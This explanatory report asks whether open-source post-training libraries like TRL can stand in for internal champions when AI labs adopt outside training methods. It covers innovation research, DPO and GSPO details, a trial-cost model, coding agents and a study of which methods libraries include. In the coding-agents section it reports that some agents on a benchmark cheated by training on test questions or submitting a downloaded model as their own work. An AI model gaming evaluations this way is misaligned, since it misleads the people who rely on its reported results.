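# Open-source training libraries and the adoption of outside methods without an internal champion

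## What does an internal champion do that a library would have to replace?

Companies train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems or behave as its developer intends. Researchers have invented dozens of post-training methods, and many of these researchers work at universities, non-profits or rival companies. For any one lab, *outside methods* are those developed by people who do not work there.

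An outside method can get into a lab through an employee who comes across it, decides it is worthwhile, argues for it to colleagues, finds resources such as computing time, and keeps working on it when the first results disappoint. Research on innovation calls this person a champion, and this report uses *internal champion* to mean one who works inside the lab.

A method can also get in through code. Its inventors often publish a *reference implementation*, public code for that one method, along with their paper. If enough people take an interest, someone may add the method to a *training library*, shared public code that runs post-training methods (some sources say "framework"). One of the best known is TRL, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that the library covers more than 75 post-training methods, is downloaded 3 million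 times a month, and aims to make those methods easy to try, compare and use. An engineer can install such a library and run a method even if she has never met its inventors and no colleague has argued for it.

A *trial* is a lab's first training run to see whether a method helps. *Adoption* means that the lab used the method in training a model that it released. *Inclusion* means that the method's code was added to the main branch of a training library. Inclusion shows that somebody wrote the code and the library's maintainers accepted it, but it is not evidence of trial or adoption. Download counts do not establish either one, since most deployments are private, as Hugging Face concedes.

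Research on hospitals made a similar separation decades ago. *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations* (Meyer and Goes, 1988) followed 12 new kinds of medical equipment through 25 hospitals in and around a large Midwestern city, and placed each of the 300 cases on a nine-step scale. People first learn of a machine, then consider it, then discuss it with colleagues. Next, someone formally proposes buying it, and the hospital weighs the proposal on medical and financial grounds, then on political and strategic ones. The trial doesn't begin until step seven, after the hospital has paid for the machine. The last two steps are acceptance and expansion.

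Public code can change this order. An engineer who reads about a method in the morning may have a small version running by the evening, before anyone has proposed using it. If the result is good, the proposal has evidence from the start. This is the basic argument for relying on public code. Whether code also gets a method through the remaining steps depends on what champions do in those steps.

### What the research says champions do

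The idea of a champion goes back at least to Donald Schön's 1963 *Harvard Business Review* article *Champions for Radical New Inventions*. Schön asked why inventors in small companies, large corporations and military laboratories found it so hard to sell truly new products to the American military, and he described the resistance to innovation in both military and business organizations. Schön's champion is the person who takes on that resistance for the sake of the invention. In 1990 Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared champions of new technology with non-champions and found that the champions took more risks and tried to influence others more often and in more varied ways.

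*An Agency Perspective on New Technology Champions* defines technology champions as members of an organization who present new technology to fellow members who might use it. The article proposes seeing champions as agents of these potential users, whereas most of the literature, by its account, treats them as allies of the outside technology who face a crowd of slow-moving users. The people who write a reference implementation are allied with their own method, but an employee who looks through ten methods and recommends one is working for her colleagues, who can hold her responsible if the recommendation turns out badly.

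The most exact description of the role is a questionnaire that Howell, Christine Shea and Higgins published in 2005. NCCMT's *Identifying champions to promote innovation*, a summary by a Canadian public-health centre, lists all 14 items under three headings. Champions express enthusiasm and confidence by promoting the innovation's advantages and pointing out why it will succeed. They persist under adversity, which includes knocking down barriers and not giving up "when others say it cannot be done". They also get the right people involved, including key decision-makers, and take problems to those who can solve them.

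Howell, Shea and Higgins kept 14 of 29 items for their scale of champion behavior, choosing those that fitted their statistical model of answers from champions, division managers and team members in 13 multinational manufacturing firms. Scores on the scale had moderate to high correlations with measures of transformational leadership (leading through charisma, intellectual stimulation and attention to individuals), but only a low correlation with the personality traits that earlier research had attributed to champions. So the scale seems to measure behavior more than personality. This is helpful here because a software package can't have a personality, but it is reasonable to ask whether something other than a champion could have the same effect as each behavior.

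### Six functions

The scale starts when an innovation is already under consideration and ends at implementation: the champion "continues to be involved with the innovation until it is implemented". A training method also needs somebody to find it and somebody to maintain it once it is in use. Because the scale comes from manufacturing, it also doesn't specifically cover making one organization's code run inside another's. Three of the six functions below correspond to the scale's three headings (vouching, securing, persisting), and the other three fill these gaps.

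- *Noticing* the method. Somebody at the lab has to learn that it exists and pick it out from the many other papers of the same month.
- *Vouching* for its evidence. Somebody tells colleagues that the published results are real and likely to hold on the lab's own models, and stakes some reputation on it.
- *Securing* people and compute. A serious trial needs engineers' time and a share of the lab's processors, and other projects want both.
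- *Fitting* the method to the lab's code. Many labs have an *in-house stack*, training code that they build and keep for themselves, and a public implementation may not run on it without a good deal of rewriting.
- *Persisting* after a failed first run.
- *Maintaining* the method after adoption, as the models, the data and the surrounding code change.

Noticing outside methods is perhaps the part of a champion's job that least needs a dedicated person. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Adam Gleave, the founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before they are presented at a conference. A lab's staff hear about methods with that kind of publicity without looking for them, but the lab may depend on one employee who reads widely to notice the rest.

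A champion's vouching is harder to do without. In the same article, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, says it is much easier to deal with somebody he already knows, because he first has to vet a stranger from the internet. He was talking about applicants in a small field where most people know each other, but papers from unknown groups need vetting too. Checking their results takes a competent person's time, and a trusted colleague's word saves some of it.

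Persisting matters because a failed first run is ambiguous. The method may not work on that model, the learning rate may have been wrong, or the engineer who moved the method into the lab's code may have introduced a bug. Finding out which can take days, and a lab with other methods to try has good reason to move on. The champion believes in the method enough to spend those days. Even a public library has to limit which methods it maintains. Hugging Face decides whether to move a method from TRL's experimental part to its stable part by weighing the work of maintaining it against how much people use it.

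### How much champions matter

Whether code could replace champions matters little unless champions make a difference. The management literature mostly assumes they make a large one, but there is less direct evidence for this. According to NCCMT, a regression in the 2005 study found a statistically significant relationship between scores on the champion scale and project performance. *Effects of Champion Behavior, Team Potency, and External Communication Activities* (Howell and Shea, 2006) also found that champion behavior predicted how well innovation teams performed.

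Both are correlations, and they could arise because people prefer to champion projects that look promising and find it easy to express confidence in a project that is going well. Stephen Markham began his dissertation, *The determinants and effects of tactics used by champions of technological innovation*, by complaining that academics and practitioners praise champions though little research has looked at what they do to promote a project or how they affect its performance. He went on to collect data from 53 champions and team members in four large firms. In 1998 he and Abbie Griffin examined the association between champions and product development performance and did not find that champions directly made products more successful. More recent reviewers have also failed to find overwhelming evidence that champions directly affect how teams carry out a project.

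This contrary finding is weaker evidence against the importance of champions than it first appears, because product success and adoption are different outcomes. A persuasive and stubborn employee can get a mediocre method adopted, or keep a bad one in use for too long. If champions do that about as often as they rescue good ideas, they would have a strong effect on what an organization adopts and little or none on how well it does as a result. The finding does rule out treating a champion's presence as a sign that the method is good.

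The causal evidence comes from medicine rather than industry, because medical researchers have randomly assigned clinics and hospitals to receive the help of a persuasive colleague. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 24 of these randomized trials. An opinion leader in this literature is a clinician whom peers find credible and trustworthy, and who passes on best practice, for instance by informal one-to-one teaching. Across the 18 trials that contributed to the main result, the median improvement in how often professionals followed evidence-based practice was 10.8 percentage points, after a median follow-up of 12 months.

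By contrast, a second review, Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, covers information that arrives without a person to present it. In its 84 studies, 32 of them randomized trials, professionals received materials such as journal articles and clinical guidelines. The median gain in the randomized trials was 4 points.

| What the professionals received | Compared with | Median gain (percentage points) | Spread of results |
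|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leader, with or without other measures | All comparisons together | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leader alone | Nothing | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leader alone | One other measure | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 |
| Opinion leader plus other measures | The same other measures | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| Printed material | Nothing | 4 | 1 to 9 |

*The first four rows are from Flodgren and colleagues, the last from Cochrane. The spread is the interquartile range, except in the third row, which rests on two trials and gives the full range.*

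The fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, because both compare a single intervention with no intervention. There, a respected colleague has roughly twice the effect of a document. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two reviews cover different trials with different clinical targets. Their ranges also overlap heavily. Flodgren and colleagues rated most of the trials in their main result as having a moderate or high risk of bias, and the effect on patients remained uncertain.

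These figures apply only loosely to AI labs. The review warns that opinion leaders "should not be confused with 'champions'", because in health care management appoints champions, and it is unclear whether they work through social influence or managerial status. Internal champions at labs are usually not appointed, so the warning applies less strongly here, but an opinion leader still does only part of a champion's job, which is to vouch for a method and perhaps help colleagues notice it. Nothing in the trials corresponds to asking for processors or rescuing a failed training run. A doctor can also change a prescribing habit alone and change it back, whereas a lab decides as a group to commit to a large and expensive training run. In most of the trials, the researchers did not clearly describe what the opinion leaders had done, so we cannot tell which of their activities produced the gain.

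The printed guideline is an equally imperfect stand-in for a training library. A guideline leaves all the work to the reader, whereas working code does some of it, so we would expect code to achieve more than a leaflet. We can't tell from the medical trials how much more. The trials do support the claim that good information on its own tends to change practice a little, and that a trusted person tends to change it somewhat more.

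### Could properties of the method do part of the work?

A second tradition in innovation research studies the innovation itself more than the people around it. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose work on the diffusion of innovations founded much of the field, identified five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt an innovation. DePaul University's *Attributes of Innovations* briefly defines each one, and the definitions apply fairly directly to training methods.

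*Relative advantage* is an innovation's technical superiority, in cost, function or image, over what it replaces. For a training method, that means a better model, or an equally good one for less compute. *Compatibility* is the innovation's fit with potential adopters' existing values, skills and work practices. The narrower term *drop-in compatibility* here means a method's ability to run on a lab's existing data, models and training code with few changes. *Complexity* is how difficult the innovation is to understand and use, and lower complexity favors adoption. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without the separate reward model that earlier methods needed, which leaves less to build and fewer ways to fail. *Trialability* is the possibility of trying the innovation without undue effort or expense. *Observability* is how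 easily people can see the results and tell others about them. In AI, benchmark scores are among the most observable results.

Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, pooled 75 articles to test how well such attributes predict adoption, and found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationship to it. Trialability and observability were not among them, which weakens the case that a library will spread a method by making it easy to try. However, a more recent meta-analysis of information technology in organizations found trialability, observability and cost to be strong determinants of adoption, and found no association for complexity. Both analyses linked relative advantage and compatibility to adoption.

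Meyer and Goes point out that only 5 of the 75 studies behind the 1982 result measured both adoption and implementation. The evidence therefore concerns the decision to adopt an innovation far more than what happened afterwards, a limit that matters for the last of the six functions.

Unlike most researchers, Meyer and Goes put attributes and an advocate into the same equation in their hospital study. They predicted how far each machine had got on the nine-step scale, adding groups of explanatory variables one at a time to see how much each improved the prediction. The hospital's surroundings, its size and structure, and its leaders' backgrounds together accounted for about 11 percent of the variation. The machine's attributes (how risky it was, how much skill it demanded, how visible its results were) accounted for another 37 percent. The last group, made up of the machine's compatibility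 with the hospital doctors' specialties, the chief executive's advocacy, and two interaction terms, together added 11 percent more.

Within that last group, advocacy had the largest standardized coefficient, at 0.28, compared with 0.15 for compatibility. The machine's own properties accounted for most of the predictive power, but an influential supporter still made a visible difference after the analysis controlled for those properties.

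However, the 37 and the 11 do not cleanly separate the effect of the method from that of the champion. The attributes entered the equation first, so any variation they shared with advocacy was attributed to them. The advocate in this study was also the head of the hospital, with influence over the budget, and an engineer who likes a paper is in a much weaker position. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because chief executives may have backed machines that their hospitals were going to buy anyway. In 75 of the 300 cases, the purchase came before the interviews, so the researchers had only people's recollections.

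Meyer and Goes also argue that even a machine has few properties that one can establish without reference to a particular organization at a particular time. The same equipment might solve an old problem at one hospital and threaten a well-established service at another. This applies strongly to software. A new trainer in TRL may take an afternoon to try at a lab that already trains with TRL, but weeks of rewriting at a lab with its own stack. Compatibility depends on both the method and the lab, and a library's maintainers control only the method's side.

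Rogers's five attributes explain why code might replace some of a champion's work across the six functions, and where it probably won't. High compatibility and low complexity make a method easier to fit. A small trial needs less compute and fewer people, so there is less to secure. An observable advantage helps people notice the method and, if the lab can reproduce it on its own models, replaces some of the vouching. None of the five attributes clearly corresponds to persisting or maintaining. A simple method has fewer places for bugs, and a shared library spreads some of the upkeep over many users, but someone at the lab still has to decide to try again after a disappointing run.

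## How does a training library lower the cost of trying a method?

A paper on a new post-training method provides a *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, along with some results and perhaps a list of settings. An engineer who has only the paper must write everything else before running a trial. The table lists the main parts and what TRL supplies of each, according to Hugging Face's guide to one of the library's methods, *DPO Trainer*, and its package page, *TRL*.

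| Part | What it has to do | What TRL supplies | What the team still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Turn the paper's equation into code | Working code for each included method | Check that the code matches the paper |
| Data pipeline | Turn prompts and answers into batches of tokens | Tokenizing, chat formatting and batching | Find the data and put it in the expected format |
| Distributed training | Spread the work over many processors | Three standard ways of doing so | Choose settings for its own cluster, with more work at the largest scales |
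| Generation | Sample answers from the model during training, for methods that need this | A connection to vLLM, a fast text-generation engine | Write or choose the function that scores the answers |
| Logging | Show whether the run is working | Standard measurements for each method | Interpret them |
| Hyperparameters | Set the learning rate and similar numbers | Defaults, and the published settings for many papers | Adjust them to its own model and data |

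Mistakes in the loss are hard to see, even though it looks like the smallest of these jobs. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven training libraries, cites earlier research on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that shaped the first generation of post-training code. In that research, choices in the code explained much of the reported gap between PPO and a rival algorithm, and one guide lists 37 implementation details for PPO alone. An engineer who gets a few of them wrong may have a program that runs without errors but trains a worse model. Many people run the same library code, so somebody is more likely to have already found the bug.

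### DPO, from equation to command

DPO learns from triples: a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*. It uses two versions of the model. The *policy*, written πθ, is the version in training, and θ stands for its weights. The *reference model*, πref, is normally a frozen copy from before DPO started. Each version assigns a probability π(y | x) to an answer *y* given the prompt *x*. For either answer, the log-ratio measures how far training has moved that probability:

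r(y) = log [ πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x) ]

The loss for one triple is then

loss = −log σ( β × [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets the strength of the preference signal. Training averages this loss over the dataset and adjusts θ to reduce it.

Before the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47.

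DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give the same loss as any other pair with that difference. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, that DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers and lower the rejected one further. An engineer who watched only the loss would not notice that the preferred answer had also become less likely. TRL's trainer logs each answer's score separately, along with the margin and the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. Someone implementing the method from the paper would have to think of logging these themselves.

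The core of the original DPO code, which Lambert reproduces, computes the loss from the models' log-probabilities in four short lines. Most training code already computes the policy's log-probabilities, so the main addition is the reference model. PPO-based training needs four models: the policy, the reference model, a reward model that scores answers and a value model that predicts the score of an unfinished answer. It also has to generate new answers throughout training, whereas DPO can use a stored dataset. DPO's reference model still takes up memory. Lambert's remedy is to run it over the whole dataset once before training and store its log-probabilities, which halves peak memory use and requires only one setting in TRL.

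The library's shortest DPO example names a small model and a public dataset, creates a trainer and starts it. If the user doesn't provide a reference model, the trainer uses the model's initial state. People who don't want to write Python can use a one-line command instead. Once a team has run DPO, it can try some related methods by changing one word, because the `loss_type` field accepts 15 values, most of them from separate papers.

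A ready-made loss doesn't always implement the full method, though. Hugging Face notes that its version of the SPPO algorithm approximates the original, and that its version of EXO is a simplified variant for pairs of answers. If either did badly in a trial, that would be only weak evidence against the published method.

Poor hyperparameters can also make a correct implementation fail. Lambert recalls that after DPO came out, people took a while to find the right data and settings, and that the learning rates that worked were surprisingly low. An engineer could not work this out from the equation. Libraries share such knowledge through defaults and worked examples, so each new team has less searching to do.

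### GSPO as a few settings

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, became public in July 2025. Pan found that its code reached TRL's main branch three days later. Many TRL users already had a working GRPO trainer, so for them GSPO was a new set of options in that trainer.

In GRPO, the model writes a batch of answers and then learns from them, often over several steps. The model changes after the first step, so the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated version of it. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio, the probability under the current model divided by the probability under the old one. GRPO computes a ratio for each token, and GSPO computes one for the whole answer by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0, GRPO uses each ratio separately, while GSPO uses the cube root of their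 product, about 1.03, for the whole answer.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page that matches papers to TRL settings, gives this configuration for the GRPO trainer:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `importance_sampling_level` | `"sequence"` | Uses one ratio per answer |
| `loss_type` | `"grpo"` | Keeps the GRPO form of the loss |
| `beta` | 0 | Removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model |
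| `epsilon` and `epsilon_high` | 0.0003 and 0.0004 | Limit how far the ratio can fall below or rise above 1 before the algorithm clips it |
| `gradient_accumulation_steps` | 1 | Updates the model after every part of the batch |
| `steps_per_generation` | 4 | Splits each batch of answers into four parts |

Only the first setting contains GSPO's new idea. The others reproduce the conditions of the paper's experiments, but they matter too. The same page gives a lower clipping limit of 0.2 for DAPO, another GRPO variant, which is several hundred times wider than GSPO's. An engineer who switched to one ratio per answer but kept DAPO's limits would be testing something quite different from the published method. Most of the GSPO values come from a section of the paper, but the source for setting `beta` to zero is a comment on a proposed code change in verl, another training library, so a reader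 of the paper alone might never have found it.

A team can also turn GSPO on without testing it. If the trainer makes only one update from each batch of answers, the current and old models are identical when it calculates the ratios, so every ratio is 1 under either method. Hugging Face warns users about this. TRL supports four of DAPO's five components but not dynamic sampling, so a trial that relies on TRL's support alone doesn't test the full method. The library has removed most of the programming from such trials, but somebody still has to understand the method well enough to know whether the trial is fair.

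Like GSPO, the methods that many libraries carry are typically compact. Pan found that the libraries offer them as one or two configuration fields or loss names, and describes an included method as "one configuration change away" for a library's users. If the library doesn't include a method, users have to take it on as a separate project.

### How TRL accommodates new methods

Hugging Face wants to add methods quickly without breaking the programs of people who already depend on TRL. Version 1.0, from March 2026, therefore divides the library's methods into two tiers. The stable tier contains supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and a related algorithm called RLOO, along with their close variants. It follows semantic versioning, a numbering convention under which only a new major version may break users' code. The experimental tier contains new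 methods that Hugging Face is still evaluating, which may change or disappear in any release without notice.

For a trial, the experimental tier is usually good enough, because the engineer needs the code to work for only a few days. A lab that adopts the method needs it to work for longer. The lab can stay on one version of the library, keep its own copy of the code, or hope the method is promoted to the stable tier. By version 1.11, for example, Hugging Face had promoted a trainer for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

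TRL's developers often copy shared logic from one trainer to another, whereas programmers normally try to write it once and reuse it. DPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, have separate trainers with separate data-handling code, and the code for GRPO matches that for RLOO almost line by line in many places. Hugging Face justifies this with the history of the reward model, which looked essential in PPO and became optional with DPO. It then came back in a different form with GRPO, where a simple program that checks a math answer can often do the scoring. Shared code built around the original reward model would have gone out of date twice. The developers did once write a common interface for "judges" that evaluate model outputs, but hardly anyone used it.

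This design probably makes methods easier to try. A contributor can add one by copying the trainer for a similar method and changing the lines that differ, with little risk of breaking other trainers. An engineer whose lab has its own training code can read most of a method in one place before rewriting it. However, the developers may have to make the same correction in several copies, which Hugging Face considers manageable as long as the copies stay closely aligned.

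TRL's methods also reach people who use other tools. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular packages for training models, build directly on TRL's trainers and have thousands of users between them. Their developers can offer a TRL method without writing it again, but a renamed argument in TRL could break both packages at once. That risk was one reason for TRL's formal promise of stability. LLaMA-Factory, another widely used package, runs DPO, KTO and PPO through TRL. One accepted contribution can therefore make a method easier to try for many teams that never chose TRL themselves.

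### When is a trial worth running?

A simple model separates a library's effect on this decision from a champion's. Let *p* be the probability, as the team sees it, that a trial will lead to a useful improvement, and let *V* be the value of that improvement. Let *B* be the cost of building a working version and *C* the cost of the computing. The trial is worth running when

p × V > B + C

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an improvement is worth 200 days of an engineer's time and the computing costs as much as 4 days of that time. If building the method from the paper takes 30 days, the trial takes the equivalent of 34 days, and *p* has to exceed 34/200, or 17 percent. If a library cuts the building to 1 day, the total falls to 5 days and *p* has to exceed only 2.5 percent.

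Suppose the team gives a method a 5 percent chance of working. Its expected value is 10 days, which is too little to justify building it from the paper but twice the time a trial with library code takes. A champion would have to persuade her colleagues that the chance is above 17 percent before they built it from the paper, whereas with library code their own estimate already justifies a trial. The library lowers the side of the inequality that measures the time a trial takes, while a champion works mainly on the other side by raising the *p* that her colleagues believe in. She may be wrong, and the model does not distinguish justified confidence from mere enthusiasm.

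The library's advantage shrinks as the trial gets bigger. If the trial needs 40 days of computing instead of 4, the probability of success required to justify it is 35 percent without the library and 20.5 percent with it, so a method with a 5 percent chance isn't worth trying either way. Library code is therefore most useful as a substitute for a champion in small first trials, and less useful when the next step is an expensive run on a large model.

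Another assumption in the model is that a good method will look good in the trial. If bugs or bad settings hid a real improvement in half of all trials of methods implemented from scratch, the required probability in the first example would double, from 17 to 34 percent. Widely used library code should reduce this risk, but GSPO shows that it does not eliminate it.

When a library makes methods quicker to try, too many become worth trying. Pan counted 1,598 papers from an 18-month period that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. Even if the library included all of them and each took 5 days to try, one engineer would need about 8,000 working days, or roughly 36 years, to try them all. A lab therefore has to rank the candidates, and the ranking depends on *p*. The library's code offers little guidance on *p*, so somebody has to read the papers, judge the evidence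 and choose.

### Coding agents as a substitute for library code

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, can now also reduce *B* by building a method directly from its description. If an agent cut *B* in the example from 30 days to 5, the required probability would drop to 4.5 percent without anyone adding the method to a library.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training from scratch. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), but no starter code, data or settings. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python functions. Its first training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, so the agent cut the dataset from about 203,000 examples to 20,000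 and started again. It then fixed a missing configuration file and finished with a score of 37.3 percent, up from zero. The agent itself cost $4.62 to run.

In *PostTrainBench* figures from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent across four models and seven benchmarks. The untrained models scored 7.5 percent, or 18.1 percent with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1 percent. The agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target, such as calling software functions correctly, but the developers were aiming for models that are good at many things. The benchmark measures whether an agent can raise a score by any permitted means, so it doesn't directly test whether an agent can faithfully implement a particular paper.

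Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. A team that lets an agent run its trials therefore has to check the reported gains, so it still has to do part of the work of vouching for the method.

More recent work suggests that agents benefit from the same kind of structure that a library gives to people. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results on *PostTrainBench* by organizing the agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, provides explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), these workflows incorporate human expertise in training. Hugging Face also plans for TRL to issue warnings that an agent can act on, for example that all the answers to a prompt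 are getting nearly the same reward, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. So an agent may well get better results with library code, even though it can work without it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest separation of engineering from research judgment. The study took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when the data given to a model has changed, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

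The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and solved every technical problem themselves except for one bug in the software that ran the agent. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested sensible hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and given up on them too soon. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within 10 hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

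A persistent champion helps to prevent this kind of failure. The agents could fix code that crashed, but they took weak negative results as good reasons to stop. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the work. Trying a published method is also easier, since the research question and approach are already settled. The engineering result therefore applies to such trials more than the rejections do, although an agent that drops a method after one poor run would be a problem in either setting.

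Agents have done better where they could measure success automatically and try again many times. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the main experiments, each agent proposed a method, wrote it as a self-contained program, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the study's human researchers. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

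The agents could search the web, read one another's results and extend one another's code. They also had a survey of the literature, in which four other agents had written an entry for each method with its loss, an ordered recipe and the hyperparameters needed to reproduce it, much like TRL's index of papers. In a comparison on sycophancy without internet access, the agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7 percent without it. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and regard the difference as suggestive. The programs are described as self-contained, which doesn't settle whether they called a library such as TRL.

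The agents mostly chose familiar methods. Of their 1,601 proposals, 56 percent used supervised fine-tuning and 28 percent used preference optimization, which includes DPO. One example in the paper uses the DPO loss given above with the same β of 0.1. For the power-seeking problem, 95 percent of the proposals used preference optimization, and Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of convergence to the dominant literature. The agents could switch when another approach scored better, but someone would probably still need to point them to a little-known method. They rarely tried reinforcement learning, because it did not fit into half an hour on one GPU. Short automated trials favor methods that work quickly on small models, so agents would seldom give a method the long run it might need to show its benefit.

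## Which methods get into a library, and who argues for them there?

A library makes a method easier to try only if it includes that method, and libraries include very few of the methods researchers publish. In October 2026, Pan, of the University of Melbourne, traced the code of seven libraries and matched it to research papers from January 2025 to June 2026. Of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, 37 (2.3 percent) had their method included in at least one of the libraries.

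The seven libraries are TRL, verl (maintained by ByteDance), NeMo-RL (NVIDIA), ROLL (Alibaba), OpenRLHF (no company), slime and AReaL. All specialize in reinforcement learning for language models, offer several algorithms, are developed in public and have at least 2,000 GitHub stars, which are bookmarks from users.

### How Pan counted

To collect papers, Pan started with 139,135 computer science preprints and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning. Each paper got one of seven labels. A paper counted as proposing a general method if its main contribution was a new or modified part of reinforcement learning training meant for language models in general, so a reward designed for one application did not count. A manual review of 200 papers matched the labels on 188 of them.

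The 2.3 percent rate covers only reinforcement learning methods, because DPO and its relatives had a separate label. A similar study of preference methods might find a higher rate, since TRL includes many variants of DPO.

On the library side, the work was mostly reading code. Each library keeps its algorithms in a few predictable places, such as a list of named losses, a configuration field or a folder of examples. Pan's program checked these places at every change to the main branch and recorded each option that appeared, disappeared or became a default. Because the same method often has several names, Pan matched every option to a catalog of 65 methods. For example, clip-higher, a component of DAPO that lets the probability ratio rise further before the algorithm clips it, is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL.

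This search found 28 of the general methods. Pan then searched each library's full history for files that cite any of the papers, to catch implementations with unfamiliar names, and found nine more. The total of 37 is a minimum, because both searches would miss an implementation with neither a recognizable option nor a citation.

The rate doesn't depend much on these choices. Four other libraries meet the same criteria, and adding them would raise the rate to 2.4 percent. Some companies describe a new training method only in the body of a report on a new model, where a search of abstracts misses it. Counting all such reports would lower the rate to about 2.1 percent.

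Included methods also vary widely in prominence. A method may be a default that runs unless the user turns it off, an option in the main code, or an example in a side folder. Only one of the 37 methods is an unconditional default, and only seven are in three or more libraries.

### More papers, about the same number of methods

A paper from June 2026 had only a few months to get into a library before the study ended, so Pan also counted adoptions over the same 180-day window for every paper. Five of the 72 general methods from the first quarter of 2025 (6.9 percent) got in within that time, as did five of the 386 from the first quarter of 2026 (1.3 percent). In each quarter between, at most seven got in.

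The libraries added three new general methods in the first quarter of 2025 and ten in the last, counting by the date the code arrived rather than the date of the paper. The literature grew faster, increasing more than fivefold over the five quarters.

Methods that get into a library usually do so quickly. Among 49 recent methods with an exact date, the median time from a paper's first public version to the method's first appearance in a library was 30 days. Pan contrasts this with scikit-learn, a general machine learning library whose rule of thumb for new algorithms is three years since publication, 200 citations and wide use. A method can't build that record in a month, so it may enter a library before anyone else has found it useful. Five methods were in a library before their papers were public, including REINFORCE++, which was there 55 days earlier. The libraries later removed only 4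 of 114 recent additions.

### What the included papers have in common

To see what sets the included papers apart, Pan compared 31 of them, all from 2025, with 150 papers that had not got into any library, chosen at random from the same quarters.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clipping limit, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
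| Added a training stage or another model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix a training failure that somebody had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Reported how much computing it used | 19% | 29% |
| Linked to its training code | 44% | 44% |

*Figures from Pan. Each row leaves out papers that did not give the information.*

The largest gap is in model size (12 of 29 included papers, compared with 14 of 141 others). Maintainers may trust results from big models more, or the gap may reflect the problems that the methods address. Most of the widely included methods fix failures that appear in long or large training runs, such as instability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. A university group that trains small models on a few GPUs may never encounter these failures. But groups that can afford to train large models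 also tend to have more staff and publicity, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Most methods tested on large models still seem to have failed to get into a library. If the 150 comparison papers are typical of the roughly 740 methods from 2025 that no library included, about 15 percent of the methods tested on large models got in, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. This is a rough calculation from small counts.

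The second gap fits the attributes that Rogers thought help an innovation spread. A method that changes one coefficient leaves the rest of the training program alone, and a user can switch it off if it doesn't help. But it isn't necessarily less work to add. The accepted contributions for such methods changed a median of 88 lines in the library's own package, compared with 80 for methods that added a loss term and 141 for those that added a stage or a model.

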